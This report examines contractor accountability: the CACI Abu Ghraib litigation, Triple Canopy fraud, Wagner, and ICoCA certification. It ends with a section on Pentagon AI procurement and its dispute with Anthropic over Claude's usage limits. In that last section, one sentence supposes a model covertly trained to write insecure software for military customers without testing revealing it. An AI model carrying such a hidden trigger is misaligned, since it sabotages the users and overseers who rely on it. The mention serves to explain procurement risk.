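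In *Mercenaries and War*, McFate (2019), a former military contractor, argues that people judge hired guards more harshly than soldiers. He compares Nisour Square with Haditha, where US Marines killed 24 unarmed Iraqi civilians in 2005. The Marines' squad leader, Frank Wuterich, pleaded guilty to negligent dereliction of duty in 2012 and served no time in prison, and the military dropped or lost its cases against the other Marines it charged. McFate wrongly writes that a court martial acquitted Wuterich, but his main point holds, because until the pardons the four contractors had been punished much more severely than any of the Marines. Putting contractors under military law would therefore not guarantee harsher treatment.

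### The Abu Ghraib verdict and contractor immunity

No contractor faced a criminal case over the abuse at Abu Ghraib, so the detainees could only sue for damages. Four of them sued the contractor CACI in Virginia in 2008, and three were still plaintiffs at the end. They argued that CACI's interrogators had conspired with military police to abuse prisoners before questioning, but did not claim that the interrogators had touched them. *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology*, the Fourth Circuit's appeal ruling of 12 March 2026, describes evidence that CACI had worried that many of its hires were unqualified, and that its Virginia headquarters received reports of abuse in October 2003 but did not intervene.

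The Abu Ghraib suit against CACI began with 20 legal claims, but only two were left by the time it reached a verdict, according to *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case*. The first jury could not agree in April 2024. In November, a second jury found that CACI had conspired in the torture and other cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment of detainees. It awarded each of the three men who sued $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, or $42 million in total.

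CACI had claimed that it shared the government's sovereign immunity, which prevents anyone from suing the United States without its consent. It reasoned that its interrogators had done the Army's work under the Army's direction. It also argued that they were "borrowed servants", for whom only the Army should answer. On paper it had a good case, because the contract documents and organisation charts all put the interrogators under military command. But the evidence showed that the Army had not supervised them adequately and that some interrogators had directed military police.

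The Fourth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Virginia and nearby states, upheld the verdict two to one in March 2026. To grant immunity, the court required the company to prove that the government had specifically authorised its actions, according to Chambers' *Enemy of All Mankind*, a legal commentary.

Two weeks earlier, the Supreme Court had rejected the idea of a shared immunity more decisively in *GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal* (2026). GEO ran an immigration detention centre in Colorado where detainees had to clean the common areas without pay or risk up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. When detainees sued, GEO cited *Yearsley*, a 1940 decision that protects contractors who do what the government has lawfully "authorized and directed".

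The justices held that *Yearsley* gives contractors a defence, not immunity. Immunity protects a defendant even if it broke the law, and spares it a trial. The *Yearsley* defence works only if the contractor followed lawful instructions, and a court may need a trial to decide that. The difference also affects how long a case takes, because appeals add time. The March appeal in the CACI case was the sixth. A defendant that loses a claim of immunity can usually appeal at once, but a contractor that loses a *Yearsley* argument before trial must now go through the trial before it can appeal.

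The Supreme Court narrowed another protection in April. In 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, an Afghan employee of a subcontractor to the engineering company Fluor, set off a suicide bomb at Bagram Airfield that killed five people and wounded 17. The military had screened Nayeb, learned of his past involvement with the Taliban, and approved him anyway under a programme to give Afghans jobs. But Fluor had to keep him in constant view whenever he left his work site. Army investigators found that Fluor had let him borrow tools he did not need for his job, which he used to build the bomb. At the end of his shift Fluor relied on a sign-out system instead of escorting him to the exit, which left him free to walk around the base for nearly an hour.

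Winston Hencely, a soldier disabled in the blast, sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. The lower courts dismissed his suit because they believed federal law blocked nearly all such claims about combat activities under military command. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices disagreed. They held that federal law may protect a contractor that followed the military's instructions, but not one that ignored them. Hencely's suit can now go ahead, but the Court did not decide whether Fluor was negligent.

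After these two rulings, a contractor's legal protection depends heavily on whether it can show that it was lawfully instructed to do what it did. Contractors therefore have a reason to want clear written instructions and a government supervisor on site, which CACI did not have at Abu Ghraib.

CACI escaped the verdict for a different reason. The detainees had sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American courts for certain violations of international law. In June 2026, in a case against the technology company Cisco, the Supreme Court ruled that judges may not create new kinds of claim under the statute. Only three old kinds might remain: piracy, violating a promise of safe passage and infringing the rights of ambassadors.

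The detainees' lawyers replied that CACI had behaved like a pirate. *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) summarises their argument that the company had acted cruelly, for profit, without a government's authority and in a place where no foreign government was in control. The court did not accept this. In a short second ruling on 28 August, also called *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026), it withdrew its March opinion and ordered the case dismissed. One judge added that piracy means robbery at sea. The ruling does not mention immunity.

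On 30 November the three men asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026), a statement from their own lawyers. If they fail, they can in theory sue again on other grounds, most obviously under ordinary state law, which *Hencely* has just made easier to use against contractors. They began with such claims in 2008 but later dropped them. After more than 20 years, a new suit would probably be too late.

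### How a shooting test became enforceable

Fraud law has held contractors to account more reliably than human rights law, because a contractor that breaks a promise and still bills for the work can be sued for submitting a false bill. The best example involves Triple Canopy, which replaced Blackwater in Baghdad in 2009.

That June, Triple Canopy also won a one-year contract to guard Al Asad air base in western Iraq. Each guard had to pass an Army shooting test by hitting at least 23 of 40 targets. According to the Justice Department, the company brought in about 330 guards from Uganda, found that they could not pass the test, and billed the government for them anyway. Its supervisors had false scorecards put in the guards' files. Omar Badr, a medic who worked for the company at the base, sued on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act, the same law that Blake Percival used against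 USIS.

The invoices contained no obvious lie. They gave the number of guards and the price but did not mention marksmanship. A judge dismissed the main claims in 2013 for that reason, but the Fourth Circuit reinstated them in 2015. In 2016, the Supreme Court set a general test in a case about unqualified staff at a mental health clinic. Under that test, a bill that describes a specific service can be fraudulent if it leaves out the breach of a requirement that matters to the government's decision to pay.

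The Fourth Circuit applied this test to Triple Canopy in 2017. The company had implied that its guards could do the job when it billed for them. The judges thought it obvious that people on a base in a war zone would care whether their guards could shoot, and they took the false scorecards as a sign that the company knew this too. Triple Canopy objected that the contracting officer's representative never read the scorecards. The court held that the representative's carelessness did not free the company from liability, since the question was whether the records could have influenced the government.

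Triple Canopy settled later that year for $2.6 million, without admitting liability. The case could get that far because the contract set a numerical standard. A court can check whether a guard hit 23 targets, but would have struggled to judge whether staff were "well-trained". The company also had to keep a written record of each result, and it is much easier to prove that a record is false than that a guard shot badly.

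The False Claims Act also makes detection more likely without the government having to hire more inspectors, because a successful whistleblower usually receives between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. Badr, for example, was on the base and could see what officials had missed.

### Do these penalties deter firms?

Triple Canopy had billed about $4.4 million for the Ugandan guards, and eight years later it paid back less than that. The act allows triple damages, but companies that settle seldom pay that much. If the gain was close to the amount billed, a settlement of this size would not deter a company even if it were certain to be caught. Legal costs and damage to its reputation would add to the penalty, but the amount is hard to estimate.

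The threat of losing future work should deter a contractor more than a fine, but the government has often kept buying from companies accused of misconduct. In July 2004 the General Services Administration, which manages much federal purchasing, decided not to debar CACI from federal contracts over Abu Ghraib. The following month the Army gave the company a new contract for interrogation work in Iraq, worth up to $23 million.

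Blackwater changed its name to Xe Services in 2009 and to Academi in 2011. In 2010 it won a State Department contract worth up to $120 million to guard American consulates in Afghanistan, and another from the CIA worth about $100 million. Leon Panetta, then director of the CIA, said that the company had bid $26 million less than its rivals and had "shaped up their act". The company agreed to pay $42 million in 2010 for breaking export rules and another $7.5 million in 2012 to avoid prosecution on related and other charges. In 2014 it merged with Triple Canopy, which had replaced it on the Baghdad contract, and both now belong to the same group, Constellis.

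Even formally excluded companies can keep existing contracts or win new ones. In 2009 GAO described a German company that the Army had debarred after its president tried to sell nuclear weapons parts to North Korea. The Army continued an existing contract and paid the company more than $4 million because officials wrongly believed they had no choice. Other excluded businesses had won new work because they changed their names or because officials did not check the list of excluded companies.

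A new contract does not prove, however, that a sanction failed. Blackwater lost its licence in Iraq and its most important contract, and its founder, Erik Prince, sold the company in 2010. If the new owners ran it better, excluding them would have punished the wrong people and left the government with one fewer bidder. Rivals could also see what Blackwater had lost because of Nisour Square. But Panetta's remark about the price suggests that the government had its own reasons to forgive the company. The threat of exclusion is weakest when the state has few other suppliers, as the State Department found with ArmorGroup in Kabul.

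Suits by victims may become a stronger deterrent now that *Hencely* has made them easier to bring. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicts that contractors will reconsider how they handle risk and set prices. If every firm adds the cost of lawsuits to its bid, taxpayers will pay for the misconduct. Lawsuits would be a better deterrent if insurers charged careless firms more, because those firms would then have to bid higher than careful ones and would gain less from skimping on training.

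### The Wagner Group

Russia's Wagner Group worked almost entirely outside the law. Mercenary activity is a crime in Russia, and the country had no law to license private military companies when Wagner appeared in 2014. Its head, the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, held large state catering contracts through his companies and depended on President Vladimir Putin's favour. Wagner fought in Ukraine and Syria while the Russian government denied any connection. McFate describes how the Russian company Evro Polis hired Wagner to capture oil fields in Syria, under a policy that gave oil and mining rights to whoever took territory from terrorists.

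This arrangement gave the Kremlin an obedient force as long as Prigozhin needed its money and protection. But the Kremlin had no contract it could openly enforce, and it could hardly prosecute Wagner's crimes while denying that it employed Wagner.

From the summer of 2022, Prigozhin toured Russian prisons and offered convicts a pardon in return for six months at the front in Ukraine. In December, American officials estimated that 40,000 of Wagner's 50,000 fighters there were convicts. This was nearly the opposite of vetting, because a murder conviction could make a recruit more attractive to Wagner. In one recruiting speech, Prigozhin told prisoners that Wagner would shoot deserters.

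Wagner also publicised its punishments. Yevgeny Nuzhin, a convicted murderer, surrendered to Ukrainian forces and criticised the war, then returned to Russia in a prisoner exchange. In November 2022 a channel linked to Wagner published a video of a man killing him with a sledgehammer. Prigozhin praised the video, and Russian authorities announced no prosecution. Such punishments may have stopped some fighters from deserting, but they did not make Prigozhin obey the state.

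In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July. Prigozhin, who had spent months accusing the ministry of withholding ammunition, refused. On 24 June his men took over the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow. They shot down several Russian aircraft, killing the crews. By Prigozhin's account, the column came within 200 km of Moscow before he turned it back under a deal brokered by the president of Belarus.

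Three days later the security service dropped the criminal case over the mutiny. The same day Putin said that the state had fully financed Wagner, spending about 86 billion roubles ($1 billion) in the year to May 2023. On 23 August Prigozhin and Wagner's military commander, Dmitry Utkin, died when their plane crashed north of Moscow. Western officials suspected an assassination, which the Kremlin denied. Machiavelli described a similar problem in Venice's dealings with its captain Carmagnola.

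Russia then brought Wagner's work under state control. The defence ministry took Wagner's heavy weapons, and two days after the crash Putin ordered members of volunteer units to swear an oath of allegiance. The ministry also set up the Africa Corps, which recruited many Wagner veterans and replaced Wagner in Mali in 2025. The ministry had begun recruiting prisoners itself in early 2023, and later replaced the six-month term and the pardon with conditional release and service until the end of the war. The Kremlin can give the Africa Corps orders through a normal chain of command, but it can no longer plausibly claim that the men work for someone else.

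## Do certification and oversight reduce misconduct?

Since 2008 governments and security companies have built a voluntary system to prevent misconduct that courts seldom punish. A company that joins promises to follow a code of conduct, can pay an auditor to inspect its procedures, and agrees that outsiders may file complaints against it. Membership has grown quickly, but there is little evidence on whether the companies' guards behave better as a result.

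### How the voluntary system fits together

The system began in 2005, when Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross started talks on the use of private force in war. In September 2008 seventeen states, including the United States, Britain, China, Iraq and Afghanistan, agreed the Montreux Document. It sets out how existing international law applies to states that hire security companies, states where the companies work and states where they are based. It also recommends about 70 good practices, such as checking a company's record and vetting procedures before hiring it, but creates no new legal obligations. In all, 59 states have endorsed it.

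The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers followed in 2010 and applies to the companies themselves. It restricts the use of force, prohibits abuses such as torture and human trafficking, and sets rules for vetting, training, weapons, incident reports and complaints. It covers only "complex environments", meaning places where unrest or disaster has badly weakened the rule of law. Civil society groups wanted it to apply more widely, but the companies successfully opposed this.

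By 2013 some 708 companies had signed the code. That year companies, governments and civil society groups founded the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) in Geneva to oversee it, with four board seats for each group. Joining ICoCA required more of a company than signing the code, and five years later the association had only 92 member companies. ICoCA's latest annual report (2025) counted 177 companies. Of these, 85 were certified, 22 were transitional members working towards certification, and 70 were affiliates, which do not need a certificate. The dataset *Private Military and Security Companies Across the Globe* lists more than 1,700 companies. The two lists use different definitions, but ICoCA probably covers only a small part of the industry.

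The code's principles are too broad for an auditor to check, so two standards turn them into detailed requirements for how a company manages itself. ANSI/ASIS PSC.1 is an American standard from 2012, and ISO 18788 is an international one from 2015. The Department of Defense helped pay to develop both, and in 2012 it began requiring its security contractors to meet PSC.1.

### What an auditor checks, and who pays

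Suppose a company that guards construction sites in Somalia wants to be certified. It chooses a commercial certification body and pays it for an audit. The auditor reads the company's policies and visits some of its operations to check that it vets its recruits, trains them in the use of force, records incidents, assesses how its work could harm local people, and gives those people a way to complain.

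The audit covers the company's procedures more than its results. An auditor checks whether the company has a working process for investigating shootings, but does not decide whether each shooting was justified. A company whose guards have shot five people could therefore pass if its records are in order.

The company then takes its certificate to ICoCA, which checks only the points in the code that the standard leaves out. MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt (2019), in *Certifying Private Security Companies*, explain that member companies and governments insisted on this to avoid duplicated work. As a result, ICoCA took the auditors' conclusions largely on trust. A company could also have only some of its operations or countries certified, and clients could not easily find out which.

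National accreditation bodies, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, are supposed to check the auditors. ICoCA accepts certificates from 15 certification bodies. Five are accredited for a specific security standard, so a national body regularly checks that they apply it properly. The other ten have only a general accreditation as auditors, so no national body checks their work against the security standard. They have passed a competency check by ICoCA, which therefore scrutinises auditors more than it did in 2019.

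The certification body also depends on the company for its fee. Few companies buy these audits, so a certification body that fails a client may struggle to replace it. USIS, which checked clearance applicants, and Kratos, which checked Microsoft's cloud security, had similar conflicts of interest. MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt add that certification bodies keep their methods secret from competitors and that companies need not publish their audit results, so outsiders cannot tell how often the fee affects the outcome.

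ICoCA itself gets a smaller share of its money from the industry. According to its accounts, it had revenue of about 1.76 million Swiss francs in 2024, with 54% from governments and 39% from companies' membership dues. It spent 266,000 francs more than it received, which cut its reserve by more than half. It spent about 77,000 francs on travel, a small sum for an association whose companies work in 106 countries and territories, although it may also have paid for fieldwork from other parts of its budget.

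### Complaints

Anyone can complain to ICoCA if they have been harmed or have reason to believe that a company has broken the code or is about to. Staff work in five European languages and may ask civil society members to help with others. They keep complaints confidential and take no action without the consent of the person concerned. This protects people who fear retaliation, but it also means that a company could stop an inquiry by frightening them into withdrawing. The board can suspend a company that has broken the code and will not correct the problem or cooperate in good faith.

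In the year to October 2025, the association received nine complaints about security companies, had seven active compliance concerns and expelled no one. It rejected nine other complaints because they were about other kinds of organisation. As of early 2019, it had never suspended a company for breaking the code. These low numbers could mean that its companies behave well, or that few people who live beside a guarded mine or pipeline know they can complain to an office in Geneva.

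In December 2024 ICoCA carried out what it calls its first field-based review, at Barrick's North Mara gold mine in Tanzania. United Nations human rights experts had written about alleged abuses there and mentioned the certified company guarding the mine. ICoCA's team interviewed guards, managers, police and local people, and found no credible evidence against the company. But the team did not investigate the Tanzanian police, who also work around the mine, so it could not establish whether anyone else had committed the alleged abuses. ICoCA gave its detailed report to the company and Barrick and published only a summary.

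### Governments that require membership

A voluntary code becomes nearly compulsory when a large customer insists on it. The US State Department's current programme for protecting diplomats, which runs until 2031, requires bidders to show that they are ICoCA members in good standing (ICoCA, 2024). If several companies bid as a team, they must all be members and comply with PSC.1, and subcontractors that provide security must be members too. A company that depends on embassy work would lose far more if ICoCA expelled it than it would from most fines.

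The requirement has been less strict in practice. ICoCA suggests that DynCorp and three other companies lost their places in the programme because they were not members, but its account also shows that some companies joined only after winning contracts. ICoCA credits the requirement with persuading them to join. That is plausible, but a company that can win a contract before joining has less reason to join.

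Swiss law requires companies that sell security services abroad from Switzerland to commit to the code. ICoCA's *Certification* names the Swiss, British and American governments among the clients that require or prefer ICoCA members. Australia, Canada, Norway, Sweden and Uruguay were also members of the association in 2025, and ICoCA's *PROMOTING RESPONSIBLE PRIVATE SECURITY* now also lists Panama and Belize. The Marshall Islands was the first country to require ships under its flag to use guards from companies accredited to the relevant ISO standard, according to Shephard Media's *Marshall plan for improved PMSCs*.

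Governments account for only part of the demand for security companies, however. Deborah Avant and Kara Kingma Neu collected news reports of events involving these companies in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia between 1990 and 2012. National governments had hired the companies in 22% of the events, local businesses in 26% and rebel groups in 9%, according to *What We Can Learn from Looking at Private Security Across Time* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2019). Even if every government insisted on certification, many companies could find other customers.

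### What the studies have found

No published study seems to have compared certified companies with similar uncertified ones. Researchers have instead studied how violence varies with a company's ownership, contract, competitors and culture, mostly using data from before ICoCA existed.

Tkach (2020), in *Private military and security companies, corporate structure, and levels of violence*, examined civilian casualties in Iraq's provinces from 2004 to 2007. Civilian casualties were more likely where companies with closed ownership worked, but not where publicly traded companies did. Tkach explains the difference as a principal-agent problem, in which employers can monitor publicly traded companies more easily because those companies have to disclose information about their performance, policies and contracts.

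The difference could also come from where the companies worked. Blackwater was privately owned and did much of its work in Baghdad, one of the most violent places in Iraq. If the government tended to send privately owned companies to dangerous provinces, casualties there would have been high whatever the guards did, because insurgents, militias and soldiers also killed civilians there. CACI was publicly traded when its interrogators worked at Abu Ghraib, but that did not help the Army supervise them.

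An earlier study, *Private military and security companies, contract structure, market competition, and violence* (Tkach, 2019), examined how the government paid companies. Companies whose contracts had no performance incentives increased the likelihood of violence, even when they had competitors. A lack of competitors had a similar but smaller effect. This suggests that a government can influence conduct through the contract, but officials may have used looser contracts for urgent work in dangerous places, where violence was more likely anyway. Incentives can also reward the wrong thing. USIS earned bonuses for finishing background checks on time while it was skipping reviews.

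*Wheeled Warriors* (2013), by the political scientist Scott Fitzsimmons, compares two companies that protected American diplomats in Iraq. It uses records of shooting incidents to show that Blackwater's guards killed and seriously injured many more people than DynCorp's did. Fitzsimmons attributes this to company culture, since Blackwater encouraged its guards to act quickly against anything that might be a threat, while DynCorp expected more restraint. But Blackwater worked mainly around Baghdad, while DynCorp spent much of the period in the calmer Kurdish north. The records also depended heavily on what the guards chose to report, and a comparison of two companies cannot separate the effect of culture from that of their other differences.

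If Fitzsimmons is right, ICoCA membership may be a poor guide to conduct. DynCorp, the more restrained company in his study, later lost its place in the State Department programme. Triple Canopy, whose supervisors had false shooting scores put in guards' files, joined the association and kept its place. These are only two companies, and both may have changed in the meantime.

*Hired Guns* (2010), a RAND Corporation study by Sarah Cotton and colleagues, used a survey of US military and State Department staff who had served in Iraq instead of company records. Most of those who had dealt with armed contractors did not report seeing misconduct, but a sizeable minority had first-hand knowledge of guards behaving in a needlessly threatening or arrogant way. The survey cannot show how often this happened, because several people may have described the same incident and those with strong opinions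 may have been more likely to reply. It also did not include Iraqis, who were the most likely to be mistreated.

### Competition and civil wars

Seden Akcinaroglu and Elizabeth Radziszewski studied African civil wars between 1990 and 2008 and found that the wars tended to be shorter when the government had hired several competing companies. They argue that a company without rivals can profit from a long war, as Machiavelli said of the Italian captains, while one that is easy to replace has to show results.

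Avant and Neu (2019) reanalysed these data in *The Private Security Events Database*. They confirmed that wars were shorter when security companies were present, but questioned whether competition was the reason. For example, a government that can afford several companies may be richer or closer to winning, and so likely to end the war sooner anyway. The length of a war is also a poor measure of misconduct, because an army can shorten a war by attacking civilians.

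*The Commercial Military Actor Database* (Petersohn, Gottwick and colleagues, 2022) has more recent data and covers more of the world. It records the companies and mercenary groups involved in civil wars from 1980 to 2016 everywhere except Europe. Ulrich Petersohn found a link between mercenaries and lower violence against civilians over the same years. We can learn little about certification from this finding, because the association certified no one for most of that period and its code was written for companies, not mercenary bands.

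Averages across the whole industry may also mislead, because many datasets count both companies that guard warehouses and companies that fight rebels as private military and security companies. *Conceptualizing private military and security companies* (2026) argues that this grouping has hidden important differences, and uses a statistical method to sort companies with similar characteristics into types. This could allow fairer comparisons, but the method does not measure misconduct.

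Misconduct may depend more on the kind of work than on the kind of company. Among American contractors, military work has been associated with more recorded violations and fewer legal consequences than other work, but companies that specialise in it have not had more violations overall. A government may therefore gain more from watching its riskiest contracts closely than from choosing certified companies. However, the records omit violations that officials never discovered, which is a particular problem in a war.

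To test certification fairly, researchers would need to know which company's guards fired each shot. News reports seldom include this, and they did not name the companies that employed most of the guards in Avant and Neu's events. Companies also choose whether to apply for certification, so those that are certified may have been more careful to begin with. Governments cannot easily assign certificates at random, but they could compare the same companies before and after certification on similar routes, using records that do not come from the guards. The State Department would be well placed to do this, although it would have to allow for its other controls, such as the 164 hours of approved training its guards must complete and their supervision by the department's own agents.

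### Self-regulation and its critics

The industry's best argument for certification is that customers can punish companies that courts cannot reach. A security company in Somalia may never face a judge, but it can lose a contract with an oil company or an embassy. On ICoCA's website, Jihad El Annan, who runs Metropolitan Security in Lebanon, says membership has given his company "a competitive advantage", and David Ware of Libertine Global Solutions in Nigeria says ICoCA's training has helped shape his workforce. Both men have an interest in praising a certificate they hold. But the commercial reasoning is sound, because a certificate can reduce adverse selection by helping customers tell which companies pay for proper training.

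Certification works only if careless companies find the certificate hard to get. MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt tested this between February and September 2018 by checking the websites of the 16 companies ICoCA had certified. The standards require companies to publish items such as a commitment to human rights and a way for outsiders to complain. None of the 16 met every requirement the researchers checked, and one met none.

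Two companies offered outsiders no public way to complain, and five had complaint systems aimed mainly at their own employees. At one company, the link to the complaints page had been broken for at least eight months. Some companies had removed human rights policies they once published. The auditors could have found all this online, so it is reasonable to doubt that they were stricter about things harder to check, such as how guards behave at a remote site.

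The researchers did not observe any guards or check uncertified companies, which might have done worse. Both had helped develop the standards and had taken part in ICoCA's work as observers, so they were unlikely to be hostile to the project. They favour keeping certification, but recommend training auditors in human rights, publishing more of what auditors find, and letting ICoCA assess the quality of audits. Some of these weaknesses may have improved now that ICoCA checks the competence of certain auditors and has certified five times as many companies.

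Their deeper objection is that the standards treat human rights as one more business risk. When a guard fires at an approaching car, the driver could be killed, but the company risks a lawsuit or a lost contract. A company that considers only its own risk will worry least about the people least able to sue. In MacLeod's earlier research, half of the uncertified companies did not mention local communities when she asked which outsiders their work affected.

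### UG Solutions in Gaza

*Anti-Islamic US biker gang members run security at deadly Gaza aid sites* (BBC News, September 2025) reported that UG Solutions, an American security company, had hired members of the Infidels Motorcycle Club to work at food distribution sites in Gaza. American veterans of the Iraq war founded the club in 2006. It uses a Crusader cross as its symbol and once advertised a pig roast "in defiance of" Ramadan. The BBC identified ten members working for the company, seven of them in senior positions. A former contractor estimated that at least 40 of the roughly 320 people UG Solutions had hired for Gaza came from the club.

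The club's leader, Johnny Mulford, ran the company's operation in Gaza from May to August 2025 and recruited the others. He is a former US Army sergeant whom the military had punished for conspiracy to commit bribery, theft and making false statements. Thakker (2025), in *Contractor Leading Security for Gaza 'Aid' Sites Part of Infidels Biker Group*, also reported that the government had once barred him from its contracts.

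UG Solutions replied that it carries out comprehensive background checks but does not screen for "personal hobbies or affiliations unrelated to job performance". It called Mulford a "trusted and respected figure" with more than 30 years' experience. The Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, which ran the sites, said that it had a zero-tolerance policy for hateful or discriminatory conduct and that its team's diversity was a reason for its success.

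The affiliations were dangerous because the guards were controlling crowds of hungry, mostly Muslim civilians. By 2 September 2025 the United Nations had counted 1,135 people killed near the foundation's sites while looking for food. It said Israeli forces appeared to have carried out most of the killings. The Israeli military said it was reviewing incidents in which civilians were harmed. UG Solutions admitted using warning shots to disperse crowds but denied that its staff had fired on civilians. The BBC's findings about the club do not show that any of its members shot anyone.

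NDTV's *Inside An American Mercenary Group Accused Of War Crimes In Gaza* reports that the company's contract was with another company, Safe Reach Solutions, which worked under the foundation's authority. The foundation was a private body, so the company did not work directly for a government. But the foundation had Israeli and American backing, and in June 2025 the United States announced $30 million in funding for it, according to ICVA (2025), an international network of aid organisations. American money was therefore helping to pay for armed guards whose company did not have to meet the membership requirement that the State Department sets for companies protecting its own diplomats. The Intercept (2025) quotes Senator Peter Welch and Representative Sean Casten, both Democrats, condemning the hiring.

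Supporters of self-regulation could fairly blame the UG Solutions case on a failure to use their system. The BBC did not report whether the company belonged to ICoCA or held a certificate, so the case does not show that an audit missed anything. The United States could have made ICoCA membership a condition of its funding, which would at least have given Palestinians at the sites somewhere to complain.

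An ordinary audit might still have passed the company. An auditor checking Mulford's file could have found a completed background check, and belonging to a motorcycle club is not a crime. To see the problem, the auditor would have had to ask how Palestinians might react to guards with Crusader tattoos, and whether those guards could be trusted to treat them fairly. The standards require companies to assess the harm they might do to local people, but the assessment is of little use if a company overlooks local communities, as many did in MacLeod's research.

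## How do governments choose AI suppliers, and what if a supplier sets limits?

The Department of Defense hired OpenAI in June 2025, and Anthropic, Google and xAI a month later, to build AI tools and agents for military and office work. Each agreement was worth up to $200 million. Even if paid in full, the four together would total less than 0.2% of what the department committed to contracts in the 2024 fiscal year. Within eight months, the department had declared Anthropic a risk to national security.

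The department praised Anthropic's work, but the company refused to allow two uses of its product. In the disputes over ArmorGroup and CACI, by contrast, the government or the courts faulted the contractors for bad work or for taking part in abuse.

### How the department buys AI

Anthropic's agreement was an "other transaction", a type of deal not covered by the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for contracts. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) explains that the regulation supplies standard clauses and a standard way to settle disputes, whereas the parties to an other transaction have only the terms they negotiate. This makes it easier to hire a technology company that has never worked for the military. It also means that if the two sides don't specify how to handle disagreements, no default rule applies.

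The department also buys AI through intermediaries. Palantir, an American data analysis company, runs the Maven Smart System, which gathers intelligence from many sources and presents it to commanders. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reached classified networks as part of that system. The department has a contract with Palantir, which has a separate one with Anthropic. A limit that Anthropic sets binds the department only if Palantir's contract with the department includes it. The Army had a similar difficulty with security guards abroad when a construction company hired the firm that employed the guards.

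Before it relied on Claude, the department checked both the company and the product. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency took 18 months to grant Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, a process that includes checks on foreign ownership. Officials also approved Claude for the most sensitive unclassified work in the cloud. Anthropic restricted how Claude could be used throughout this time, and nobody at the department treated the restrictions as a security risk.

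In May 2026, after the relationship had broken down, the department announced agreements to put AI from other companies on its classified networks. These companies included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI.

### Rules for buying AI in the United States and Britain

Two memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, guide federal purchases of AI. The first, M-25-22 of April 2025, tells agencies to avoid becoming locked in to one supplier. Agencies should secure the right to move their data and models elsewhere, and bar suppliers from training commercial products on non-public government data without permission. The memorandum also favours American AI.

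The second, M-26-04 of December 2025, requires large language models to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It also tells agencies to obtain documents from suppliers, including their acceptable use policies, so the White House at the time regarded these policies as routine paperwork.

The rules are weakest for national security systems, such as the networks that carry intelligence or control weapons, where a faulty model could do the most damage. The first memorandum does not cover these systems, and the executive order behind the second allows exceptions for them.

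On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered Department of Defense officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also told them to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military work. Tillipman reads this as covering a model's trained refusals as well as the wording of contracts. In March the General Services Administration drafted a similar clause for civilian agencies, which would bar AI systems from refusing to produce an answer or analysis because of their suppliers' policies.

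The British Ministry of Defence puts more of the burden on its own staff, whereas Hegseth's order limits what a supplier may restrict. JSP 936, the ministry's November 2024 directive on dependable AI, requires each major part of the ministry to have a senior official responsible for AI. A team that buys or builds an AI system must assess the ethical risks, make clear which people are responsible for its use, and keep evidence that it works as intended. The riskiest projects need approval from senior officials or ministers. Like Hegseth's order, JSP 936 is an internal policy, and the ministry can change it without asking Parliament.

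Governments have agreed much more easily on excluding suppliers from hostile countries. In February 2025 Australia banned the products of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, from government systems and devices. The American defence act of December 2025 banned China-based engineers from the Department of Defense's cloud systems. It also required the department to remove DeepSeek's AI and barred contractors from using it on the department's work.

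Such bans address two dangers. Anything a user types into DeepSeek's own service may go to servers in China, where the authorities could demand it. An agency could avoid that by downloading the model and running it on its own computers. But the model might still have been trained to behave badly in certain situations, for example by writing insecure software for a military customer, and testing might not reveal this. The bans are crude because they exclude models based on origin, but they are easy to apply.

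### How the Anthropic dispute began

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers with looser terms than the commercial one. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills people without a human decision.

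In autumn 2025 the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its platform for giving staff access to commercial AI. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

Anthropic thought Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without supervision, given the consequences of a mistake. It objected to surveillance mainly because it thought existing law was inadequate. American agencies have bought phone location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. An analyst could once follow only a few people this way, but an AI model could combine such data with other records to profile millions. Anthropic argued that Congress had not written the existing laws with this in mind, so requiring use to be "lawful" offered too little protection.

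An argument about a secret operation made matters worse. Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation in a conversation with another contractor. Press accounts that Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Nobody has established whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or the software. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

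On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and told him that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable. But he gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier's products from its systems and contracts. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the second treated as essential a product that the first treated as too dangerous to use.

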